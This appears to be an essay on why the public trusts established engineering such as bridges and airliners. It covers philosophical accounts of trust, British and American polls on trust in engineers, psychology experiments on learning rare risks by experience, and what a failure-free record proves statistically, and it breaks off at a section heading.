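# Public trust in established engineering and when it is misplaced

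## What people trust when they trust engineering

Most people depend every day on engineering they cannot check. They drive over bridges, board aircraft and live below dams, and if asked why they trust these things, most would probably say that they nearly always work. They are inferring present safety from past success. That inference is usually a good one, but it has sometimes failed badly, for experts as well as everyone else.

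The inference is strongest in established engineering fields, such as bridge building and civil aviation, which have settled design methods, written standards and a long record of products in use. A layperson is anyone who relies on a field's products without the training to check its claims. That includes nearly everybody, since a bridge engineer is a layperson about aircraft. The philosopher Philip Nickel adds in *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011) that even a well-trained scientist or engineer could not know enough to make a calculated choice about most of the technologies they rely on.

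### The bridge, the method and the theory

A driver crossing a road bridge who claims to trust engineering could mean any of three things. The first is the particular bridge holding up the car, with its girders, bolts and foundations in their current condition. The second is the method used to design it, including the loads the designers assumed, the formulas they used, the tests they ran on the steel and the allowances they took from the written standard. The third is the theory behind that method, which explains why loaded steel bends, buckles or cracks. The driver has probably never distinguished between them.

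A bridge, the method used to design it and the theory behind that method can fail separately. A bridge can be bad although the method and theory are sound, because a contractor left out bolts or salt water has been getting into a joint for thirty years. A method can be bad although the theory is sound, if the mechanics are right but the assumed lorries are too light. And a bridge can be good although the theory is wrong, if the error falls on the safe side or the designers left enough room for it. Engineers measure that room by the safety factor, which is calculated strength divided by expected load. If a bridge is designed to a factor of 2 and an error in the theory makes its real strength 40 per cent lower than calculated, it can still carry 1.2 times its expected load, so ordinary traffic won't reveal the error.

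In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge over the Saint Lawrence. The trouble was that Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had extended cantilever construction (arms reaching out from the piers over the water) beyond the range in which engineers had used it before, without enough testing. During construction, engineers and workers on the site saw growing signs of strain in the steel, but Cooper was out of touch with the site. Dozens of workers died. The collapse did not weaken the cantilever bridges already in use elsewhere.

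### Reliability and failure rate

Engineers commonly measure a product's dependability by its reliability or its failure rate. Reliability is the probability that the product works without failing for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. Failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, flight, year or use.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in civil aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours when safety planners set out to bring the number below one. The planners assumed that a large airliner has about 100 separate failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and they divided the limit of one accident in 10 million hours equally among them. This limited each condition to one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

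The website MathPages turns that rate into a probability. Over 10 million flight hours, a system that only just meets the target has a 1 in 100 chance of failing catastrophically, or 99 per cent reliability. (For a constant failure rate λ, reliability over a time t is e^(−λt), and here λt is 0.01.) Over a single ten-hour flight, the same system is 99.999999 per cent reliable, so a reliability figure is meaningful only with the period it covers.

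The unit used to measure risk matters too, because some hazards grow with the length of a flight while others arise once per flight. MathPages compares one system of each kind, both of which just meet the target on ten-hour flights. On two-hour flights, the once-per-flight hazard is spread over two hours instead of ten, so its hourly rate is five times as high.

In American regulation, a failure this rare counts as "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines the phrase in words, as a failure that nobody anticipates in the whole working life of all the aircraft of a type. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some emergency escape equipment and cabin lighting from the probability requirement. Reliability estimates need stated conditions, and so many things can lead to an evacuation that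 nobody can work out the odds. For that equipment, the agency asks for particular design features or specific demonstrations instead.

### Reliance, confidence and trust

The driver on the bridge has no such figure and has never asked for one. Instead, the driver has a track record, the known history of successes and failures of this bridge and others like it, and some attitude that the record has produced. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what to call this attitude, and their disagreement matters for what could justify it.

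Reliance is the least demanding term. It means acting as though something will work, with or without any attitude towards the people who made it. A University of St Andrews summary of Katherine Hawley's philosophy of trust gives the example of a friend who cannot help gossiping. Others can rely on that friend not to keep a secret, but nobody would call this trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that shaped the modern debate, distinguishes trust from reliance by how people can respond when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them. Baier also noticed that people can go on relying on something after they stop trusting it. People whose local shop has sold poisoned food may have no choice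 but to keep buying there, anxiously.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry reports that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but disagree about what the extra element is. Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill. On Hawley's view, to trust people or institutions is to rely on them and expect them to meet a commitment to those who depend on them. Hawley's view better fits the public's dependence on engineering, because nobody expects a bridge designer to feel goodwill towards each motorist.

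A bridge makes no commitments, but Nickel argues that people who rely on one also rely on engineers they have never met and presume to have designed it with care. Trust in engineering is therefore "linear but indirect", unlike trust in a doctor, whom the patient meets in person. The engineers' commitment is still real, and some make it in a ceremony. After the Quebec collapse and a second disaster at the same place, Canadian engineers began a ritual in which new members of the profession pledge their responsibility to society and receive a ring. The public now also relies on more parties. Blame after a failure shows whom people had been trusting, and Nickel observes that the Quebec collapse brought distrust on Cooper and his profession, while the recent bridge failure in Genoa also brought it on the motorway company and government overseers.

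Nickel is doubtful about trust in the bridge itself. He asks how trusting it to hold the car differs from merely relying on it to, and replies that the word "trust" arguably explains nothing further. In his 2011 paper, he had argued the opposite. When a driver turns the key, he wrote, the driver relies on the ignition firing. The carmaker's employees do nothing at that moment, so any trust must be trust in the car. Trust adds a sense of entitlement to the performance. A gambler who has bet on heads has no reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, but someone whose good coin will not register in a vending machine feels that it was supposed to work.

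The earlier argument is persuasive about anger, but it is less helpful to a driver deciding whether to cross. A feeling of entitlement shows mostly after a breakdown, and it is no evidence that the breakdown won't happen. Nickel also requires a judgment that the thing is likely enough to perform to be worth relying on, and that judgment needs some basis.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes confidence from trust by whether the person sees a choice. People on a Sunday walk are confident that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them. They do not weigh the alternatives, and if it happens they blame something outside themselves. Trust applies when a person could have declined and may come to regret not doing so, as when buying a used car or leaving a child with a new babysitter. For Luhmann, the difference does not depend on how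 probable the bad outcome is. If the local paper prints a photograph of a crack in a bridge, and there is a ferry two miles downstream, crossing the bridge becomes a decision and therefore a matter of trust, even though the odds of collapse may be exactly what they were the day before.

His account of why people neglect such dangers contains two reasons that are worth prising apart. One is that the danger is very rare. The other is that "you do not know what else to do". Rarity is evidence about the bridge. Having no alternative is a fact about the driver, and a village with a single bridge will go on crossing it whether or not it is sound. Some of what looks like public confidence in engineering is surely of this kind. Confidence proper is an expectation drawn from experience that something will go on working, close to what the sociologist Georg Simmel, in a phrase that Frederiksen quotes,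 called "weak inductive knowledge". (A statistician's confidence level is a different thing altogether.)

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that philosophers who reserve trust for people have overlooked a form of it. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone who trusts a rope, a ladder or the ground this way is disposed to accept that it will do its job and to turn away questions about whether it will. Nguyen's best evidence is his own experience after another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have rated their goodwill and responsiveness the same, but he could no longer put their reliability out of mind.

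He also describes how people acquire the attitude on purpose. Novice climbers usually know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but many are frightened anyway. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them jump off the wall just above their last anchor repeatedly, until they are bored. With this evidence, they become so at ease that they can concentrate on climbing. The falls do not make the rope any stronger, and if anything they wear it slightly.

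One could object that talk of trusting objects is metaphor, and that a climber who speaks of trusting a rope really trusts its manufacturer. Nguyen has a good reply to the second point. A climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the maker's intentions don't settle that. He is less concerned about the first point, since even a metaphor would need explaining. Annalisa Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) goes further in the same direction and treats trust in objects and surroundings as a stance people must already have before they can form any justified beliefs.

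It is clearest to say that the driver has confidence in the bridge and trusts the people responsible for it, and that Nguyen's unquestioning attitude describes how both feel from the inside. Because this attitude resists small reasons for doubt, it saves a great deal of attention, but it can also stay the same while the bridge gets worse. Nguyen allows that people can hold it alongside general doubts. A memory researcher can publish on the failings of human memory and still act on her own recollection of a doctor's appointment. In the same way, an engineer who knows the history of collapses can drive home over a bridge without questioning its safety.

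### Misplaced trust and poorly grounded trust

Trust in a piece of engineering, such as a bridge, can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It is misplaced when the bridge is less reliable than the person thinks. It is poorly grounded when the person would have the same reasons for trusting the bridge whether or not it was reliable, which can happen even when the bridge is sound.

| | Reasons that tend to change with the thing's reliability | Reasons that would be the same either way |
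|---|---|---|
| **As reliable as supposed** | A sound bridge, which a driver trusts because inspectors examine it regularly and close bridges that fail | A sound footbridge, which a walker trusts because it looks massive and has fresh paint |
| **Less reliable than supposed** | A bridge with a cracked girder, after a competent inspection that finds nearly all such cracks and missed this one | The Quebec Bridge in 1907, for anyone who trusted it because earlier and less ambitious cantilever bridges had stood |

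Grounds for trust come in degrees, as reliability does. In the case of the Quebec Bridge, earlier cantilever bridges gave some reason to think that the type could work. But they were almost no guide to whether Cooper's larger version was strong enough, because they would have stood either way.

Authors use different terms for these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust "well-grounded" when the trusted person really is trustworthy and "justified" when there is good evidence for it, so its "well-grounded" is the opposite of "misplaced" in this report. Trust can also be too low, as when a passenger is terrified of an airliner but calm in the taxi to the airport. Calibration is how well the strength of people's trust matches the reliability of what they trust, so both too much and too little trust count as poor calibration.

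Nickel argues in the 2011 paper that people's reasons for trusting something matter even when it deserves their trust, because belief without good reasons is easily lost. Plato gives the same answer to a puzzle in the *Meno*, where a traveller with a merely true belief about the road to Larissa arrives as surely as one who knows the way. Someone who joins a website because friends have had no trouble with it may abandon it after one friend's complaint, even when the friend was at fault, while someone who knows that an independent body checks the site has a reason to think twice. With structures, poorly grounded trust can also last too long. Someone who trusts a bridge because its paint is fresh will keep crossing it after the steel underneath has rusted through.

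### The everyday argument in six premises

Few people reason their way onto a bridge, and Nguyen is right to separate what trust is from how someone came by it. But one can still ask what would have to be true for the driver's unquestioning reliance to be reasonable. Written out, the argument behind "it has always worked" runs roughly like this:

1. The field's products have seldom failed.
2. Such a record shows that failure is very unlikely.
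3. The thing the user relies on now is of the same kind.
4. The record shows that the field's claims are correct.
5. What produced the record still holds.
6. If any of this were false, competent people would notice and act.

So it is reasonable to rely on this thing without checking it, and to believe the field about things it has not yet built.

If there are only eleven examples of a design, someone can accept that none has failed and still doubt that failure is unlikely. Saying that the present bridge is "of the same kind" also means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to predict this one. That class could be all road bridges, steel bridges, bridges of this age or bridges that this county maintains, and their records may differ a good deal. Each record also depends on inspections, repair budgets, experienced staff and the weight of the traffic, any of which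 can change while the bridge looks the same.

The claim that competent people would notice a problem differs from the others because people can rely on it when they cannot judge the others themselves. A driver who cannot assess a sample size or a reference class can still assume that somebody else has. Polls in which the public rates engineers highly suggest that many people do assume this, though most laypeople can judge experts only by outward signs. Nickel's doubt about the word "trust" also stops applying here. Experience of bridges can support the claims about past failures and similar cases, and "confidence" describes the result well enough. But whether inspections still happen, and whether someone will act on a bad finding, depends on people keeping a commitment. At Quebec, competent people noticed the problem, but action came too late.

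Premise 4, that the record shows the field's claims to be correct, is the only premise a driver on an ordinary bridge doesn't need. The driver can reason that bridges of this kind have held, that this is one of them, and that the conditions are the same, so it will very probably hold. That reasoning doesn't depend on any explanation of why steel is strong. Similarly, bakers made good bread for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive, and their customers were right to expect the next loaf to rise.

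Premise 4 becomes necessary once someone wants to go beyond what engineers have tried. A span longer than any before it has no close precedent, so the record can support it only indirectly, by showing that engineers understand structures in a way that also applies at the new length. The same holds when dam engineers predict how an existing dam would behave in a flood larger than any it has met. In such cases laypeople are no longer just using a product, because they also have to believe a claim. Nickel calls trust in engineering practical, a matter of relying on things, and trust in science theoretical, a matter of believing claims. Premise 4 is the step from practical to theoretical trust, and it is easy to take without noticing. The earlier cantilever bridges gave people excellent reason to drive over them, but they would have justified Cooper's design only if they had shown that engineers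 understood why those bridges stood and could use that understanding to predict what would happen in a more ambitious one.

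## How routine success becomes public confidence

Almost everyone who lives among good roads and airports would accept the first premise of the everyday argument, that the products of established engineering have seldom failed. They are right, but hardly any of them have looked at the record or could say how many bridges their country has and how many fell last year. If their certainty comes from something other than the record, people could feel just as sure in a place where the record was worse.

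### What the polls ask

The usual evidence that the public trusts engineering comes from opinion polls. The best known in Britain is the Veracity Index, which the polling company Ipsos began in 1983. For the Ipsos *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), interviewers telephoned 1,022 British adults aged 16 and over between 5 and 11 November 2025 and asked whether they generally trusted each of 28 types of people "to tell the truth, or not". Ninety per cent trusted engineers, compared with 92 per cent for nurses, 85 for doctors, 81 for scientists, 61 for the ordinary man or woman in the street and 9 for politicians.

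That appears to be the latest edition as of early December 2026. Ipsos (2026) published a separate 31-country poll in September, in which doctors ranked first with only 58 per cent, but its respondents judged whether people are trustworthy, which is a different question, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

The engineers' score has changed little in recent years. It was 89 per cent in 2020, when only 6 per cent of respondents said they did not trust engineers, according to the Engineering Council's *Engineers the UK's third most trusted profession* (2020). It fell to 85 per cent in 2023 and was back at 90 per cent by 2024. Engineers appear in the index because a professional body, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), has partnered with Ipsos for seven years to include them, according to the IET's *Engineers rank among Britain's most trusted* (2025). The partnership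 is no reason to doubt the score, but there is more reason to question the IET's *Trust in professions* (2025), which treats the score as a sign of the profession's reputation for "honesty and reliability".

Ipsos asked only about honesty. A respondent could think engineers are truthful and still believe that half the country's bridges need repair. An honest engineer can also be wrong, and could go beyond what engineers have tried, as the designer at Quebec did in 1907.

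American polls have the same limitation. Gallup asks people to rate the "honesty and ethical standards" of various fields from very high to very low (wording reprinted in Medical Economics, 2024). In 2023, 60 per cent of Americans rated engineers high or very high, third in the list HealthExec published, behind nurses (78 per cent) and veterinarians (65). The figure was 66 per cent in 2019, according to NIEE, an engineering ethics institute, but Gallup's *Ethics Ratings of Nearly All Professions Down in U.S.* shows that ratings of nearly every profession fell over those years.

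Gallup's December 2025 poll left out engineers but included building contractors, and *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reports that as many Americans rated contractors positively as negatively. Drivers depend on the contractor as much as on the designer, because a contractor can leave out bolts. They also depend on whoever pays for inspections and repairs. In Britain that is often a local council, and only 30 per cent of Ipsos respondents trusted local councillors to tell the truth. Yet British motorists don't seem nervous on bridges, which suggests that their confidence rests on something other than a belief that everyone responsible is honest.

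### Shared values and people one never meets

*Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026), a report from the Policy Institute at King's College London, suggests one possible source of public confidence. It used a YouGov survey of 4,262 UK adults, conducted from 8 to 11 May 2026, in which 63 per cent rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten. High trust was associated less with believing that scientists are expert than with feeling that they are "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'* reports that supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the least likely to feel this, at 32 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of Conservatives, 60 per cent of Labour supporters and 71 per cent of Greens.

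Trust also varied with scientists' employers. In Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 34 per cent had high trust in scientists who work for private companies and 42 per cent in those who work for government. Forty-six per cent of the public agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders dislike.

The breakdown by party in the Veracity Index is some evidence that trust in engineers doesn't work the same way.

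| Trust them to tell the truth, November 2025 | Engineers | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 90% | 81% |
| Labour supporters | 95% | 93% |
| Conservative supporters | 95% | 87% |
| Green supporters | 92% | 88% |
| Reform UK supporters | 88% | 68% |

Each party's supporters make up only part of a sample of about a thousand, so a gap of a few points means little. But the spread is 25 points for scientists, which is hard to put down to chance, and 7 for engineers. Reform supporters generally trust professions less than the whole sample does, averaging 44 per cent against 52 per cent across all 28 groups (Ipsos, 2025), but engineers are an exception.

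One possible reason is that engineers seldom tell the public anything that divides the political parties, whereas climate researchers often do. Another is that the word "engineer" covers many people in Britain, including those who repair boilers, and Ipsos gave respondents no definition. The IET cites a count in which engineers make up 19.3 per cent of the UK workforce. By a definition that broad, most people have met an engineer, though hardly anyone has met the designer of a bridge they use.

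A third possibility is that people infer engineers' honesty from the fact that things work. If a bridge stands, they assume that whoever built it is trustworthy. In that case, the 90 per cent partly results from the public's confidence in bridges, and nobody can cite it as independent support for that confidence. The poll has no follow-up question that would separate these explanations.

Researchers who study risk perception have long distinguished trust from confidence. According to the psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, trust grows from a sense that the people in charge share one's values, while confidence grows from past performance. With Heinz Gutscher, they tested the distinction in a survey of Swiss adults, published in 2003, about the electromagnetic fields from mobile phone equipment. Respondents who thought the people responsible shared their values tended to trust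 them, and those who thought well of past performance tended to have confidence. Both trust and confidence were associated with greater willingness to accept the technology.

A single survey can show that these attitudes occur together, but it is weak evidence about which produces which. Electromagnetic fields were also a subject of public dispute, which bridges mostly aren't. Still, the distinction between trust and confidence fits the polls rather well. The King's College survey is largely about trust in this sense, and the Ipsos question is about honesty, which is closer to trust than to confidence. Neither pollster asked people whether they expect the next bridge to hold. For ordinary engineering that expectation probably matters most, because motorists have a lot of experience of bridges and almost no contact with the people whose values they would have to judge. Shared values are more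 likely to matter when people have no experience to go on, as when a company proposes a new kind of power station near a town.

### What fifty safe crossings feel like

Confidence from routine success builds up without anyone paying attention to it. A driver who crosses a bridge safely every day stops noticing it after a few months. The driver experiences each of those successes firsthand, but failures happen elsewhere, usually to strangers, and people hear of each one once, if at all. Climbing coaches produce the same effect on purpose when they have novices fall on a rope until falling bores them.

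Users' experience of a product depends little on how safe it is. Suppose a product fails on average once in every 1,000 uses, and that failures are independent. The chance of 50 uses without a failure is 0.999^50, or about 95.1 per cent. If another product fails once in a million uses, the chance is 99.995 per cent. The first product is a thousand times more dangerous, but only about one in twenty of its users would see it fail in 50 uses.

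If one airliner flight in 1,000 crashed, there would be a crash or two every day among the flights using a single busy airport. Yet a passenger who had taken 50 flights under those conditions, and had heard nothing about anyone else's, would most likely feel safe.

The chance of having met a rare failure rises slowly with experience. At 1 in 1,000, someone needs 693 uses to have an even chance of meeting one failure. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, do the same calculation for doctors who give the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. If 2 in every 10,000 injections lead to a seizure, a doctor must give 3,466 to have a 50 per cent chance of seeing a case, and 23,024 to have a 99 per cent chance. Few doctors will ever give that many. A commuter who crosses a bridge twice a day for 50 years makes 36,500 crossings. If each crossing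 carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, 96 commuters in 100 would retire without experiencing one. An unbroken run of successes therefore feels much the same at any of the failure rates that engineers argue about, though what it proves statistically is a separate matter.

People can judge a product's reliability better if they pool what they know. If 10,000 people in a town each use the 1-in-1,000 product 50 times, they should expect about 500 failures in half a million uses, and about 490 of them will experience at least one. Together, the townspeople have excellent evidence that the product is bad, but the other 9,500 will find this out only if those who had failures talk about them or somebody keeps a count.

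Users also rarely learn about near misses, because engineers usually put several safeguards between a fault and a disaster, so most faults never reach the user. For example, a lift's main brake might slip once in 1,000 rides, with a backup that catches it 99 times in 100, so that both brakes fail once in 100,000 rides. Someone who rides 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of having been in the lift when the main brake slipped, and a 1 per cent chance of having been in it when both brakes failed. If passengers could see the brake slipping, most regular riders would know that something was wrong. But the backup works so smoothly that they remember each slip as another good ride.

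The maintenance firm may log each time the first brake slips. Its engineers can then multiply how often that happens by how often the second brake fails to catch, and so estimate the danger long before anyone is hurt. Passengers can judge only by their own rides. Similarly, when inspectors find a cracked girder and replace it overnight, the morning's drivers remain as confident as before, or possibly become slightly more so.

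### Experiments on learning the odds by experience

Psychologists have studied what people do with samples like these. Most of this work began with an experiment by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They had 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, choose between gambles for small sums of real money. There were six pairs of gambles, and each student saw three. Half the students read the payoffs and odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble. Each click produced one outcome drawn at random from that gamble, and the students could click as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for money.

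In the pair that most resembles a rare engineering failure, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Choosing the certain loss is like taking the ferry two miles downstream because the bridge has a crack in it. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had learned by clicking. Over the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every pair, the difference was in the direction one would expect if the students who clicked treated rare outcomes as rarer than they were.

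The main reason was that the students clicked so little. The median student stopped after 15 clicks across the two buttons, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would suggest. Small samples make this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent outcome, the average number of hits is two, but Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 people will get one hit or none, while only 323 will get three or more. What the students saw then shaped what they chose. They picked the gamble with a bad rare outcome 92 per cent of the time when that outcome had turned up less often than expected, and half the time when it had turned up at least as often as expected.

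Later studies have mostly found the same thing, though the average effect is smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled 80 data sets on choices from experience and 48 on choices from stated odds, covering more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how it is defined. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it grew as the rare outcome got rarer. It was much smaller when both options were risky. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome in over a third of trials. *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* (2021) reports that adolescents and adults both took more risks when the rare outcome was the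 bad one.

### Is it only a small sample?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that Hertwig and colleagues had mistaken a statistical effect for a psychological one. According to prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choices between gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues thought their students had given them too little, and called for a second theory to cover choices from experience. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen instead of the true odds. Most of the choices then fitted prospect theory.

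They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University and asked them to estimate the odds. The students' estimates closely matched what they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. So the students remembered their samples well and gave plenty of weight to any rare outcomes they had seen, but many had not seen any.

The objection is partly right. Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but they found that some of it remained in cases with practically no sampling error. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that the rest comes from differences in how people remember and represent the odds.

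This argument matters a good deal to the psychology of choice, but on either account, never having seen a technology fail is enough to make people confident in it. Fox and Hadar's account is, if anything, the more troubling one, because the confident user has made no error of memory or judgment that a course in probability could correct. The user correctly remembers seeing no failures; they happened to other people.

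Choices on a computer screen differ greatly from trusting a suspension bridge, though. The rare outcomes in the 2004 experiment had probabilities between 1 in 40 and 1 in 5, which no engineer would call rare, and the worst of them cost the students 64 cents. Collapses are also about as extreme as outcomes get, and *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) found that people neglect rare outcomes less when they are also extreme. But participants in that experiment had learned about the extreme outcomes by experiencing them, so the finding offers limited reassurance about people who have never experienced a collapse. The effect of never encountering the rare outcome probably does apply to bridges, because it doesn't depend on a psychological bias and because people are less likely to encounter failures the rarer they are.

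### News of failures pulls the other way

Drivers also learn about bridge collapses from the news. Hertwig and Wulff count media coverage as a form of description, along with warnings and statistics, and people who learn of a rare risk from a description tend to give it too much weight. Merely presenting an event to people can increase the weight they give it. In one study they cite, people who were asked to imagine events such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested judged those events more likely. News photographs of a road deck lying in a river may have a similar effect by showing people what they would otherwise have to imagine.

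News reports also usually omit the number of bridges that stood, which readers need to judge the risk. The students in Haifa who read the odds saw the figure "10 per cent", whereas someone who reads about a collapse gets a detailed account of one failure and no total to compare it with. That reader may be more frightened than the record warrants, like a passenger who dreads flying but relaxes in a taxi.

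The caution that follows an accident can fade within months. In a study of young drivers that Hertwig and Wulff describe, those who had been in a severe collision braked and cornered more gently for at least two months. In the third month their risky driving rebounded, though it stayed below its old level. The effect of reading about someone else's crash would probably wear off sooner, as each uneventful trip restores confidence, but polls taken after real accidents are better evidence on that. Communities can forget too. A study of 1,300 settlements with a history of major floods found that by the second generation people were moving back towards the river.

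People also give a warning more weight if they receive it when they start making a decision than if it comes after a run of safe experiences. Engineers' warnings about old structures nearly always come after such a run, often one of several decades. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone of greatest danger around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, in spite of volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to leave. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate the residents' state of mind with a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 quiet years, it puts the chance of a quiet tomorrow above 99.9 per cent. Residents are right to expect a quiet tomorrow, but the formula assumes that the chance of an eruption is the same every day, which may not be true of a volcano. People who live behind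 levees are in much the same position.

News coverage presumably raises fear most for failures that are sudden, deadly and easy to film, such as air crashes. It does much less to raise fear of corrosion, inspection backlogs or a lift brake that slips without causing an accident. So even if alarming news and reassuring experience balance out overall, people can worry too much about one kind of failure and too little about another.

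### "I would have heard"

The news gives a driver better evidence that bridges seldom collapse than fifty safe crossings do. The driver can reason that if bridges in this country fell down often, the papers would have reported it. This draws on many people's experience instead of one person's. More collapses would also lead to more headlines, but they would probably not change what one driver sees. For a disaster that kills people in public, in a country with a free press, a lack of reports is good evidence that such disasters are rare, though it doesn't give the driver a failure rate.

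A lack of reported failures is good evidence of safety only if failures are reliably reported. This reasoning works for airliners, because a crash anywhere makes the news worldwide. It is weaker for a household appliance that occasionally starts a fire, since each fire is a local story and nobody may connect them until an investigator does. It hardly works at all for near misses, because a newspaper may never hear that inspectors found a cracked bridge girder in time, and the council has little reason to publicize it. So a driver who has heard of no collapses can fairly conclude that there have been few, but can't tell how many bridges have come close.

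Also, few drivers probably reason this way. Most were at ease on bridges as children, years before they read a newspaper. Children would grow up just as much at ease in a country whose government censored all reports of collapses, so most people become confident before they think of the good argument for it, if they ever do.

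## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a driver has a record of every bridge of this design, and none has ever fallen. The second premise of the everyday argument is that such a record shows failure to be very unlikely. How unlikely depends mostly on the length of the record, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The result should reassure a driver who only wants to cross the bridge, but it is less reassuring for the council that owns the bridge and wants to know whether it will last another fifty years.

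### The rule of three

If a product fails with probability p at each use, and one use doesn't affect the next, its chance of surviving n uses is (1 − p)^n. A product that fails on average once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 95.1 per cent chance of surviving 50 uses.

A long clean record is evidence against high failure rates, because a high rate would make such a record very improbable. Statisticians often rule out any rate that would give the record less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The highest failure rate p that remains possible after n clean uses is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is 0.0498, so pn has to be about 3. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3/n after n uses without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. Using 1 per cent instead of 5 raises the limit to 4.6/n, because e^(−4.6)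 is 0.01. The rule works equally well for hours, flights or years.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives figures for engineers planning a test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, they need 46,000.

By this rule, someone who knows only that fifty crossings of a bridge went well can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 1 in 17 crossings. A commuter's 36,500 safe crossings lower the limit to about 1 in 12,000.

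The bridge's own record is much longer. If it has carried 20,000 vehicles a day for 50 years, it has had 365 million safe crossings, and the limit is about 1 in 120 million per crossing. That is strong evidence that the bridge will stand for the next minute, and no sensible driver would worry about the remaining risk. But the council plans in years, and the limit from 50 years without a collapse is 3/50, or 6 per cent a year, so the same record is weak evidence that the bridge will last the next decade. The two limits agree because a year contains 7.3 million crossings, each with a limit of about 1 in 120 million.

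The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this bridge's failure rate is below the limit, although Ladkin, like many others, explains confidence levels in roughly that way. That chance also depends on what one believed about the failure rate before seeing the record.

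### The odds of lasting as long again

Bayesian statisticians start with a belief about how plausible each possible failure rate is, called a prior, and then give more weight to the rates that make the observed record probable. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this method to work out what an observer with no prior belief should conclude from a clean record. Software suits the question because programs don't rust or crack, so every failure comes from a mistake that was there from the start.

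The calculation goes as follows. An observer who has no idea of the failure rate treats every rate as equally plausible. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing t0 hours without a failure is e^(−λt0), so after seeing them the observer gives each rate that much weight. High rates end up with hardly any. At a given rate, the chance of lasting another t hours is e^(−λt), and the observer averages this over all the rates, using the weights. The weights alone add up to 1/t0. Multiplied by the chances of lasting, they add up to 1/(t0 + t). Dividing the second sum by the first gives the answer:

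chance of lasting t more hours = t0/(t0 + t)

If t equals t0, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and that is all a clean record can offer an observer who knows nothing else. For a bridge that has stood for 50 years, the formula gives these figures:

| Further time | Chance that the bridge lasts |
|---|---|
| One day | 99.99% |
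| One year | 98% |
| Ten years | 83% |
| Fifty years | 50% |
| One hundred years | 33% |

The observer in this calculation is also 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 3/t0. In this special case the confidence level and the degree of belief are the same number, which may be why people so rarely notice the difference between them.

Laplace's rule, (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Hertwig and Wulff applied to the residents around Vesuvius, is the same idea for things one counts. Laplace derived it by treating every probability of success between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. An easy way to remember it is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and take the proportion of successes.

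Suppose all eleven bridges built with a design method have been sound. By Laplace's rule, the twelfth has a 12/13 chance of being sound, about 92 per cent. After 100 sound bridges, the chance for the next one is 99 per cent. But after n sound bridges, the chance that the next n are all sound is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is 52 per cent for eleven bridges and just over 50 per cent for a hundred. For an untried method, the rule gives the first bridge an even chance of being unsound. Nobody thinks bridge engineers are that bad, so applying the rule to them ignores what we already know about their work.

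### What a strong prior does

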